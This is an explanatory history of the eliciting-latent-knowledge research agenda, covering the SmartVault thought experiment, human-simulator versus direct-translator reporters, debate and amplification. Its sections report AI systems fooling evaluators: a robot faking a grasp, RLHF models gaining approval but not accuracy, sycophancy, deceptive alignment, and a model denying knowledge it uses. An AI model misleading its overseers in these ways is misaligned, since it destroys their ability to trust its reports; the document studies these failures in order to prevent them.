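# Eliciting latent knowledge: how the research agenda began and where it went, 2021 to 2026

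## What the problem is

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. The name dates from December 2021, when *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC is a research organisation that works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

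"Latent" here means hidden from whoever is asking. Sometimes the AI system has more data than the person does, but knowledge can also be hidden when both have the same data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which restates the problem formally, gives the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner feeds to a human. Because the human cannot interpret the laser readings, the drone's software may have a much better idea of an object's size and distance, and adding another sensor would not fix the human's inability to read the existing ones.

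### Training on human judgements

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights. An input, such as a sentence or a video frame, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network combines the numbers from the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. Training begins with weights that produce nonsense. A formula called the loss measures how far each output is from the desired one, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough repetitions, the outputs become good. No programmer writes the rules the network follows. The loss usually depends only on the outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples get the same loss, even if they work quite differently inside.

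A network's activations are the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. They can hold information that has not yet appeared in the output, or never will. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a language model's activations into readable text. When researchers used it on a model completing a rhyming couplet, the text pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme before the model had written the word. The tool sometimes invents details, but anyone can check a planned rhyme against the line that follows.

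Developers can easily write a loss for predicting the next video frame, because they can compare the prediction with the real frame once it arrives. Nobody has a ready formula for "do a good backflip", so developers ask people to judge the results. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which Christiano co-wrote, describes an early form of this method. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the robot trains to score well with that model. About 900 choices were enough for it to learn a backflip.

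OpenAI also reported a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but that kind of fix requires someone to notice the failure first.

Language models can fool people with arguments in much the same way. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small models on signals that stood in for human approval, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the current name for the method.) Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14.3 percentage points, depending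 on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering set-up, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. Some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so these figures are not estimates of how often current systems would mislead careful experts. Still, misleading outputs appeared even though the researchers had not set out to reward deception.

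Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for one such error, agreement with a user's false belief. If the answers that the model gives before this training earn a higher average reward when they agree with the user than when they correct the user, even light training makes agreement more common. Under heavier training, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate, so the averages no longer determine the result. Raters who like hearing their own views produce this kind of reward, and the training amplifies their bias. There is little to amplify if the model already answers a question the same way whatever the user thinks.

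### The guarded diamond

Christiano and his co-authors illustrate the problem with a toy example. An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators, the moving parts that shut doors or spring traps. Its core is a network called the predictor, which takes the first part of the camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that will follow. People rate how good these forecasts look, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The SmartVault searches many action sequences and carries out the one that scores best.

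Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the camera lens, as in a retelling on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The footage shows a diamond on its pedestal, and a person watching approves. A plan that lets the thief succeed therefore scores as well as one that keeps the thief out, and it may be easier to find. This requires no hostility towards the owner, because the search selects for footage that people like.

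The predictor, though, has forecast the footage correctly, and it could hardly have done so without tracking the theft. A theft normally leaves an empty pedestal on the screen, so the predictor can get from a theft to a picture of a diamond only if its activations reflect the photograph over the lens. In that sense the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge, but one of their working criteria is that some feature of the internal computation correlates reliably with the fact and thereby improves the predictions. A predictor that forecast a diamond regardless of events would have no knowledge of the theft for any method to elicit.

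More cameras would catch this thief, but the search would then favour plans that fool all the cameras. Christiano and colleagues would rather not depend on cameras improving faster than the owner's own security system finds ways to fool them. They instead propose asking the predictor what happened.

### Two reporters that pass the same test

To do that, they add a reporter, which is either a second model or an extra output on the first. It takes the predictor's internal state and a question and gives an answer. The reporter needs training too, and people can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand. The obvious plan is to train it on those scenes and hope it keeps answering honestly in scenes nobody understands. The training set can include thefts, and even tampering if it is clumsy enough for a person to see.

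At least two different reporters would score perfectly on such a training set. A direct translator answers by putting what the predictor knows into human terms. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person watching would believe, and gives that as its answer. Here is how each would respond to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | What a person would answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
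|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily tapes up a photograph | A hand, then a crooked picture | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, and nobody can use that case for training because the person labeling it would get it wrong. In every other case the reporters have the same loss, so training on those cases doesn't favor either one. If a faked scene enters the training set with the wrong label, the human simulator scores better than the honest reporter because it reproduces the mistake. An owner who ends up with a human simulator gains nothing, since it only repeats what the faked footage already led the owner to believe.

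Friedl and colleagues describe the same problem in a system that learns from an engineer's labels to mark code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, the system may have learned to predict what the engineer would say rather than judge whether the code is correct. The difference shows only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Their paper states this as two theorems. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that a system can learn, then every fully capable system ends up as an "evaluation simulator", their broader term for the human simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between capable systems may still produce the simulator. The second theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" in the title suggests, since it establishes only a risk and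 covers only indifferent methods. In practice, gradient descent is not indifferent, because it finds some solutions more readily than others. Developers can also examine a system's activations, not just its behaviour. Much of the work on ELK tries to exploit one of these two facts.

A predictor's conclusions might be hard to translate into human terms, which weakens a decent argument that gradient descent would favor translating them over simulating a person without extra help. The argument is that the predictor has already interpreted the scene, so translation looks like less work, and Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight. Translation might be hard because people think in terms of diamonds and robbers, while a predictor might keep track of what occupies each point in space, or use concepts with no human counterpart. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research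 Center's announcement of the report, named this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

### What counts as an honest answer

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives whatever the system itself considers most probable, so an honest answer can be false. In their example, a weather-reporting system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but not sunshine, and has to say whether the sun was shining. Its best guess is the honest answer even if it is wrong, and ELK requires only the honest answer.

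The Alignment Research Center's goal is also limited to honest answers to "straightforward" questions, those with an unambiguous right answer. Christiano and colleagues call this the narrow version of ELK. They count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows it is wrong.

In one of their examples, an AI system represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks it whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. The system should say yes even if it has no concept of a lasting chair, because "same chair" is how people explain why the thing looks as it did. If somebody has secretly swapped in a lookalike, then "it has been sitting there the whole time" is plainly wrong, whatever the system's concepts. Narrow ELK does not, however, have to settle whether a strawberry that an AI system builds from scratch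 is really a strawberry.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance the narrow version would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If people can find out whether they are actually safe and well, rather than just appearing so on camera, they could leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves. The researchers concede that narrow answers would not expose subtle manipulation, such as a conversation that slowly changes someone's values, and their ideas for handling that separately are tentative.

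### Probes and deceptive alignment

Researchers often start reading a network's internal state with a probe, a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information from the network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word for simple classifiers that they attached to each layer of a network without altering the network. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results; a high total might mean "this statement is true". Probes take little compute and remain in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares several designs for Google's Gemini models.

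The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a probe's high accuracy shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the network may never use it. For ELK, a probe is in effect a very small reporter, and one fitted to human labels could detect "people would call this true" as easily as "this is true". It could also detect something else. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested probes and other methods on political claims, and most of the methods tracked a claim's political leaning better than its truth. Wen and colleagues tried a kind of probe that was almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own models, which had become misleading through ordinary feedback.

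A human simulator has no aim of its own and misleads people only because it has learned the wrong rule for answering. In deceptive alignment, by contrast, a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve other goals later. Such a model could answer every test question honestly until lying served those goals. Christiano and colleagues expect that techniques for solving ELK would also help with deceptive alignment, since in both cases training has to favour an honest model over another with the same loss. They do not claim that solving ELK would remove the danger by itself.

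### From 2016 to 2026

The idea has roots in 2016, when researchers asked how an overseer could learn enough of what an agent knows to judge its actions. The December 2021 report gave the problem its present form, and early in 2022 ARC offered prizes for solutions. Late that year ARC turned towards a mathematical theory of explanations, while other groups began trying to read knowledge out of language models directly. Between 2023 and 2025 ARC developed the theory, and experimenters tested ways to detect when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason, which is a related problem. In 2025 and 2026 ARC has worked on estimating a model's behaviour from its weights. Other researchers have built models that hide specific knowledge, so that they can practise eliciting it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes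 a model that acts on the user's gender but denies knowing it.

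## From informed oversight to the ELK question, 2016 to 2021

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, posed the informed oversight problem, using art plagiarism as an example. Suppose an overseer rewards an agent for original pictures. Copying an existing picture and altering a few details may be much less work for the agent than inventing a new one. To catch this, the overseer would have to compare the result with every picture the agent could have copied, whereas the agent needed only one. If the overseer misses the copy, the agent gets its reward, and further training makes it a better plagiarist.

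A cleverer overseer does not necessarily solve this. *Informed oversight*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a strong agent that scores a weaker agent's work, and warns that the scores can still be wrong. They are safe to maximise only if the weaker agent cannot predict the strong agent's mistakes. An agent that has just copied a picture, for example, can predict one such mistake very well.

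The overseer needs to know everything the agent knows about how good its action is. A trained agent gets much of that knowledge from gradient descent on an enormous number of examples. The overseer can study the same examples, but its explicit reasoning might miss some of what the agent learned from them.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano planned to make the overseer more capable as the agent improved. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks that no single person can judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Imitating human judgement might give poor designs, and waiting to see how each design worked out would take ten years per data point. A person could instead split the question into smaller ones about usefulness, cost and risk, split those again, and give the pieces to copies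 of the AI system being trained.

The paper calls the person H, the AI system X, and the team of H with several copies of X "Amplify". X learns to give, in one step, the answer that the whole team would have reached. The team then gets copies of the improved X, so its answers improve too. In the 2018 version four processes run at the same time:

1. H takes a question, asks X a series of subquestions, and combines the replies into an answer. The system records each of H's decisions.
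2. A second model, H′, learns to predict those decisions, so that the person does not have to work through every question.
3. H′ stands in for H and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

At first, X answers at random, and H can answer only easy questions without help. X learns to copy those answers, which lets H answer slightly harder questions with X's help.

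One of the paper's five test tasks shows the climb clearly. A permutation σ sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and the question is where item x ends up after k steps. H can look up a single step, and splits longer journeys in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one extra step if the number is odd.

H can therefore work out two or three steps without help. Once X has learned those, H can ask X twice and reach four to seven steps. The next round reaches fifteen, and so on up to 63, without anyone giving X the correct answer to a long journey.

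X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them, while X needed only 6,000 to 24,000 worked decompositions per task. But H was a short program written for each task, and the answers were already known, so the experiments could not show whether people can break up messy real questions in this way.

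Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano at OpenAI, explained the method on the podcast AXRP (2021). A model first imitates a person doing small tasks. The next model imitates that person working with the first model's help, which makes a tree two levels deep, and each repetition adds a level. The imagined end point is a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Researchers call this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

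The 2018 paper's main assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. Even a 10% improvement would give X something to learn from. This is enough for progress on capability, but safety also requires the team to have all of X's knowledge. The paper expects that in many real applications X would be trained to maximise a reward from the team instead of imitating its answers, which brings back the plagiarism problem. If X's weights contain knowledge that the team cannot access, X can find a transport plan that the team rates highly but that this knowledge would show to be bad.

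### An attempt to define "better informed"

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tried to write that condition down. He called a question-answering system "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any computation simple enough to compare with it. A computation does not come with a list of its beliefs, so an observer has to ascribe beliefs to it. One observer might assume that a chess program wants to win and infer from its moves that it "believes" a pawn is worth a certain amount. Another might assume that it wants to play like a human and infer different beliefs. A universal system has to do at least as well as the beliefs produced by every reasonable method of ascription.

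To compare two sets of beliefs, the definition takes the point of view of a third party, such as the engineers who must decide whether to trust the overseer. Write 𝔼 for the engineers' expectations, 𝔼₁ for the overseer's and 𝔼₂ for the agent's. The overseer dominates the agent if, for every bounded quantity Y and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[Y | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[Y] | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)].

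Suppose Y is the cost of a tunnel, and the engineers learn that the overseer's estimate is about 2 billion dollars and the agent's is about 3 billion. The left side of the equation is the engineers' own best estimate after learning both estimates, and the right side is the overseer's 2 billion. For the two sides to be equal, the engineers must ignore the agent's higher number. They can do that only if they think the overseer has already taken account of anything the agent might have noticed.

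No fixed overseer can dominate every computation. The definition therefore lets the overseer grow with the computation it faces and use that computation as a hint, for instance by inspecting a network's activations. In the comments on the post, Christiano gave the example of an agent that designs a computer with a hidden back door. If the back door would work, a universal overseer would know about it.

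An obvious weakness, acknowledged in the post, is that the definition depends on who is asking. The equation fails for any fact that the engineers know and the overseer does not. One commenter also objected that nobody can deduce a system's beliefs from its behaviour without first assuming how rational it is. Christiano called the definition preliminary and thought none of the practical schemes he listed would satisfy it without some additional mechanism.

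Christiano worried most about computations that "just work", such as a program selected by a search because it predicted well. Such a program might simulate a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. The simulation would contain a great deal of information about them, but an overseer could use that information only after finding a "bridging" hypothesis that connects arrangements of atoms to people. Christiano hoped that finding this hypothesis would not be much harder than finding the simulation, but he had no proof. The owner of the SmartVault would need the same sort of hypothesis to get from the predictor's activations to a statement about a diamond.

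### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In debate, a method related to amplification, two AI systems defend different answers before a human judge. An argument might be far too long for the judge to read, but the debaters would choose which part to examine, and an honest debater would direct the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument. Researchers hoped this would let a person supervise arguments of almost any length.

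Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics questions, with people playing both the debaters and the judges. The dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, when debaters exploited ambiguous words, the new rules let an opponent cross-examine a saved copy of the debater that could not see how the argument had developed since. The researchers found no rule change that stopped what they called obfuscated arguments.

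Their simplest illustration asks whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a test in cryptography, has any prime factors. The honest debater cites a test that can show a number is composite without finding its factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number N and claims that there is no prime factor below N and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but cannot say which, because knowing would be progress toward factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would defeat a real debate, since a judge might notice that factoring is much harder than checking the test.

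A version in formal logic is harder to dismiss. A dishonest debater can defend a false claim F by choosing a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserting both "A" and "if A then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater can defend each of them in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, still with exactly one false. After twenty rounds there are about a million claims, one of them false. The honest debater is sure that F is false, but each claim looks almost certainly true, and a judge who checks one at random will almost never find the false one.

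An honest argument can look much the same, because it may also be long and a single mistake may ruin it. A dishonest debater can therefore say that it probably contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano reported that they could build hard-to-distinguish obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. One honest argument they drew out for comparison had around 30 steps with less than half of it expanded. Experts can often reach an answer quickly by using experience and concepts that an explanation for a layperson has to do without. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* later described this gap in terms of computation: a calculation that is short in a form an AI system can judge may be too long for the system even to write out in a form a human can judge.

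The earlier optimism had come from complexity theory. If debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can in principle settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems whose full arguments would be exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people could trust little beyond the class MA, where a debater can write down a proof of manageable size and a judge can check it, so an elaborate debate adds much less. Amplification has the same difficulty. A person may split a question into subquestions that X cannot answer, and people cannot always tell that split from a good one without unpacking the entire tree.

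They saw this as a failure to reach a wider goal, getting models to "honestly tell us everything they know". A model that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences should also say what they are. The aim of ELK was therefore already in print by the end of 2020, though not under that name.

### Inaccessible information

Debate deals mainly with knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning. Models also acquire knowledge by finding patterns in data, and there may be no argument, however long, to inspect for this kind of knowledge. Christiano (2020) described this case in *Inaccessible Information*, six months before the debate results. He imagined a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Its developers can check the predictions against her words. The model may also keep track of what Alice is thinking, because that helps explain what she says, but the developers cannot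 check a report of her thoughts.

Information is "accessible", in the essay's terms, if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable things right also gets this information right, as when a model trained to predict the next hour and the next day turns out to predict the next month. All other information is inaccessible. For instance, what a bank statement shows is accessible, but how much money the customer really has may not be. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives a scientific example. People who had machine learning but not Newton's mechanics could train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions and get excellent forecasts. They would not learn Newton's laws from those forecasts, even if the network relied on something equivalent.

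The developers could try training the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts, rewarding answers that are consistent and believable. Christiano objected that two quite different models would do well under this training. One translates its internal representation of Alice into words. The other replaces the question "Is Alice happy?" with "Which answer to this will please the person training me?" He called this second approach the instrumental policy and thought it might be simpler to learn, because it needs only that substitution, whereas the honest model needs new machinery to put its internal representation into words. A weak model would predict poorly what pleases its trainer, but a model that predicts people well could pass every check that an honest one passes.

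Christiano also gave an early version of the argument that an honest model needs to do less computation, but he did not see how to use it. Developers could favour the model that does the least computation over the one with the simplest description, but he thought this would probably reduce performance.

Ignoring inaccessible information would also be harmful. Christiano compared it to running a company entirely by experiments on easily measured outcomes. The company would deplete whatever it did not measure, including customers' goodwill and code quality. AI systems that could use inaccessible knowledge to plan in pursuit of their own goals might outcompete people who could not. He concluded that amplification and debate were probably not enough alone, although he described the argument as informal and thought there was a reasonable chance that one of its gaps would lead to a solution.

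### Imitative generalisation

A month later he had a candidate, which he called learning the prior. Barnes later explained a simplified version under the name imitative generalisation. A prior is a judgement of how plausible a hypothesis is before looking at the data. In ordinary training, a network fits the examples and then extends the pattern to new cases in whatever way its weights determine. Imitative generalisation would instead search for lessons that people find plausible and that explain the examples, and then have people apply those lessons to the new cases.

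Barnes's illustration uses photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs every husky stands on snow, but in the new ones some stand on grass. A network may have learned that a lot of white in the lower half of a picture means "husky", which fits the old photographs perfectly. The people doing the labelling know what dogs are but do not know the breeds. The procedure would go like this:

1. People rate how plausible various sets of notes about dog breeds are, and a model learns to predict their ratings. Call a set of notes z.
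2. People look at labelled photographs and judge how likely each label would be if the notes were correct. Another model learns to predict these judgements.
3. A search looks for the notes with the highest value of log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where x is a photograph, y is its label, and the sum runs over all the labelled photographs.
4. People use the winning notes to label a random sample of the new photographs. A final model learns from this sample and labels the rest.

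"A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a white lower half" explain the old photographs equally well, so the sum is the same for both. The choice then depends on the prior, which is higher for the first because people find it far more plausible. The final model also imitates people on photographs from the same collection as those it will label, so it never has to generalize from questions people can judge to questions they cannot.

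This protects only the average quality of the answers. In the discussion of the proposal, a commenter described a model that gives a catastrophic answer so rarely that it would probably get through training unnoticed, and Christiano agreed that such cases would need a separate safeguard.

A more basic difficulty is how to write the notes. A large network's knowledge may fill more text than anyone could read, so Christiano wanted to use amplification or debate to help people consult it. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Notes that told a blind person how to recognise a husky pixel by pixel would be far too long. Barnes suggested that z could instead be a neural network with written annotations, such as "neuron 327 indicates dog ears". A person could reject a false annotation if the rest of the network made it implausible. For example, they could doubt that a detector was for snow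 if it could trigger the husky label without any contribution from ears, tail or fur. But nobody knew what annotations would be enough for a person to understand everything in a large network.

When Christiano first proposed imitative generalisation, he said he no longer knew of a candidate for a fundamental obstacle to amplification and debate. Within a year he was more guarded. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano (2021) wrote that the method would sometimes need a neural network to translate between a model's thinking and human language. Training such a translator raises the problem the method was supposed to avoid. The December 2021 report still included the method among its proposals.

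### From two policies to two reporters

*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* returned to the simplest possible approach. Developers train an AI system to do some job, such as making money, and also train it to answer questions, using only questions that people can answer reliably. If the system buys a share because it expects a merger, and expects the merger because it has inferred that executives are holding talks, it should mention both the merger and the talks. Christiano wanted answers that draw on the same knowledge the system uses to do its job, not a justification of the purchase.

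He called honest answering the intended policy and contrasted it with the instrumental policy, which now meant any way of gaming the loss function, such as learning to predict what a human would answer. In seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, he had found that many of the optimists expected capable models to learn the intended policy. He gave two reasons to doubt this. Mistakes in the training answers favour a system that reproduces them, and a system that already has to predict people can reuse that ability instead of building a translator from scratch.

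*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* was his attempt to remove these two advantages. Part of the idea was to offset the information needed to specify the translator by saving information elsewhere. If people answer some class of questions correctly, a system that already contains the right answers can rule out every model of a person who would get them wrong, so it needs less information to specify how people behave. To deal with mistakes in the labels, he proposed adding a more elaborate labelling process that could catch errors made by a simpler one.

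It did not work as it stood. Christiano soon wrote that he did not think he had succeeded. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of further work with him, identified many problems and could fix only some of them. A reader also pointed out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, so even a truthful system may need a detailed model of people to match the wording in its training data. Christiano replied that training could penalise only answers that were unambiguously worse than an alternative, though he was not sure this would be enough.

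In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), he also called for experiments on whether a model that learns to be honest where people can check will stay honest where they cannot. He suggested translation learned without paired texts as a test case. One commenter on the post doubted that rewarding plausible answers would help. If honesty did not generalise by itself, the commenter expected this training to make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, which could hide the problem. Wen and colleagues later found some support for that worry in language models whose approval ratings rose while their accuracy barely changed.

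The last step towards the report's set-up was to consider a system that does not think in human terms. *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* begins with an idealised human, who imagines possible states of the world, s. Each state would produce certain observations, O(s). Given actual observations ω and a question q, the human works out how probable each state is and answers accordingly:

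HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

If a stolen diamond with perfectly faked footage and an untouched diamond produce the same ω, the right-hand side is the same for both, and so is the answer. An AI system may describe the world by quite different states and may know which situation is real. But if it answers by predicting what the human would see and then applying this formula, its answer won't reflect that knowledge, even if it carries out every step perfectly.

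Researchers had already asked how to match two descriptions of the world, a problem they called ontology identification. *General alignment properties* gives the example of an imagined agent that values diamonds and finds them by looking for atoms in its model of the world. The agent would have trouble finding diamonds if it came to believe in a physics without atoms.

In the December 2021 report, the intended policy became the direct translator, and the human simulator replaced the instrumental policy. The instrumental policy had covered any way of gaming the loss. The human simulator is narrower, which made it a precise test case for any proposed training method. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, the unfinished product of a week's work with Christiano on mismatched world-models, now opens with a note saying that ARC's report has made it obsolete.

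## The December 2021 report

Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to train the reporter that would produce a direct translator no matter how the predictor worked inside. They allowed only a little more computation than it takes to train the predictor alone, because developers might otherwise build powerful systems without the method. Some of the ideas they rejected might have worked with unlimited computation.

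### The builder and the breaker

They tested ideas by playing a game with two roles:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning one way the predictor and the people might reason about the world.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case.
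4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the case is impossible, and can demand more and more detail in the hope of finding a contradiction.

If the breaker's case survives, the builder needs a new strategy, and otherwise the breaker needs a new case. Christiano and colleagues hoped to find either a strategy that nobody could break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments, or a case that defeated every strategy and made them doubt that ELK was possible.

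The breaker only has to describe a failure that could happen. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a follow-up from the same month, makes no claim about how likely its failures are. But the builder can sometimes show that a failure is impossible. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes an objection to imitative generalisation in which an AI system predicts everything by simulating atoms. He then realised that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. A more modest version of the objection remained, in which the system takes some shortcuts but still uses concepts unfamiliar to people.

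Christiano and colleagues preferred this game to experiments at that stage partly because they could reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. The models of 2021 were also too weak to show some of the failures that worried them. A method that relies on people being able to outsmart the AI system might work until shortly before the system became dangerous, which would leave little time to find another. Christiano still expected practical work to eventually dwarf theoretical work, and he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming.

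### Two Bayes nets

In the report's main test case, the predictor and the people each use a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables connected by arrows, with a rule for how probable each variable's values are, given the variables that point to it. A tiny net for the vault might have arrows from "a thief took the diamond" and "there is a photograph over the lens" to "the camera shows a diamond". Working backwards from what the camera shows to the probability of a theft is called inference. In a large net, inference can take a great deal of computation because many combinations of hidden causes could explain the same evidence.

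The predictor starts with the first part of the video and the planned actions. It infers the probable values of its other variables, including the second part of the video. A person sees the actions and both parts of the video, and infers the values of the variables in the human net.

The two nets may divide up the world differently. The human net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator would search these points for the diamond and choose the matching value in the human net. A human simulator would take only the video and the actions from the predictor, and use the human net to infer where the diamond is.

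Real neural networks are much messier than a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues replied that a realistic predictor would probably do something like inference in a Bayes net some of the time, and that it would be odd for a good method to fail just because the predictor was tidy. They had tried other simple test cases, including logical deduction, and found similar counterexamples. These counterexamples are a good reason to distrust a method meant to work on any model, but a weaker objection to one that exploits some regularity of real networks. Such a method could fail in an imagined world and still work on every system anyone builds.

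### Better training data

The obvious plan fails because all the labels come from people who have only watched the video. Instead, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and believes the footage. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets this case wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

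The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on the training examples, but it still uses only human concepts. If the SmartVault later corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors unknown to humans, the reporter will report that nothing is wrong.

Showing the labellers readings from extra sensors, which the predictor never has to forecast, would have a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that a reporter might work out with little computation which sensors exist, predict their readings too, and answer as a person who had seen all of them would.

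AI assistants could also teach the labellers by running experiments and explaining the results. The report generously assumes that debate or amplification makes these assistants honest and as helpful as they can be. The breaker answers that gradient descent may learn some things more efficiently than any process people can follow. AlphaFold, for example, is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more compute than training a more powerful AlphaFold that only makes predictions. When the compute budget runs out, the predictor may have learned things that the labellers still do not know, and a reporter can simulate these better-educated labellers.

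If gradient descent learns faster than people do, perhaps people could adopt what it finds. This is imitative generalisation, except that people adopt a changed human Bayes net instead of the notes about dog breeds. But the net that predicts the video best may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so a person using it could predict every pixel without knowing whether the diamond was in the room.

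People might be able to work this out by studying the net. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to aliens handing over the program that simulates our universe, along with the tool that turns it into video. Science might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules, but people who were given the program might need perhaps only a few years to find ordinary objects in it. However, Christiano and colleagues could not say how people would recognise the right match between any such net and their own concepts. Without a way to recognise it, people are again looking for a reporter that fits their labels, and they may again find a human simulator.

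The problem can arise without mismatched concepts, although they make it harder. The later impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues assumes that the developers and the AI system use the same variables. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), the Alignment Research Center had already suspected that better data would not be enough and that the loss would have to depend on the model's internal structure.

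### A penalty for complexity

The rest of the report's proposals therefore add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = error on the questions + λ × penalty

Here the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the labels contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator both have zero error, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss, however small λ is.

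The simplest idea is to penalise complex reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. Developers could also train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need only a few concepts, but the simulator might still need most of the human model.

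The breaker makes the predictor bigger. Suppose the bigger predictor describes the world in terms of physical fields, and someone asks how many people are in the room. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects, and finally people. Every extra layer can make the translator longer, but the simulator stays the same length because the human model has not changed.

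An appendix shows how this could happen in the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by John Conway. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and explain changes in these counts by imagining objects that sit still, flicker or move. A direct translator needs an object's exact pattern of cells to find it, while a human simulator needs only people's rules for how the object behaves.

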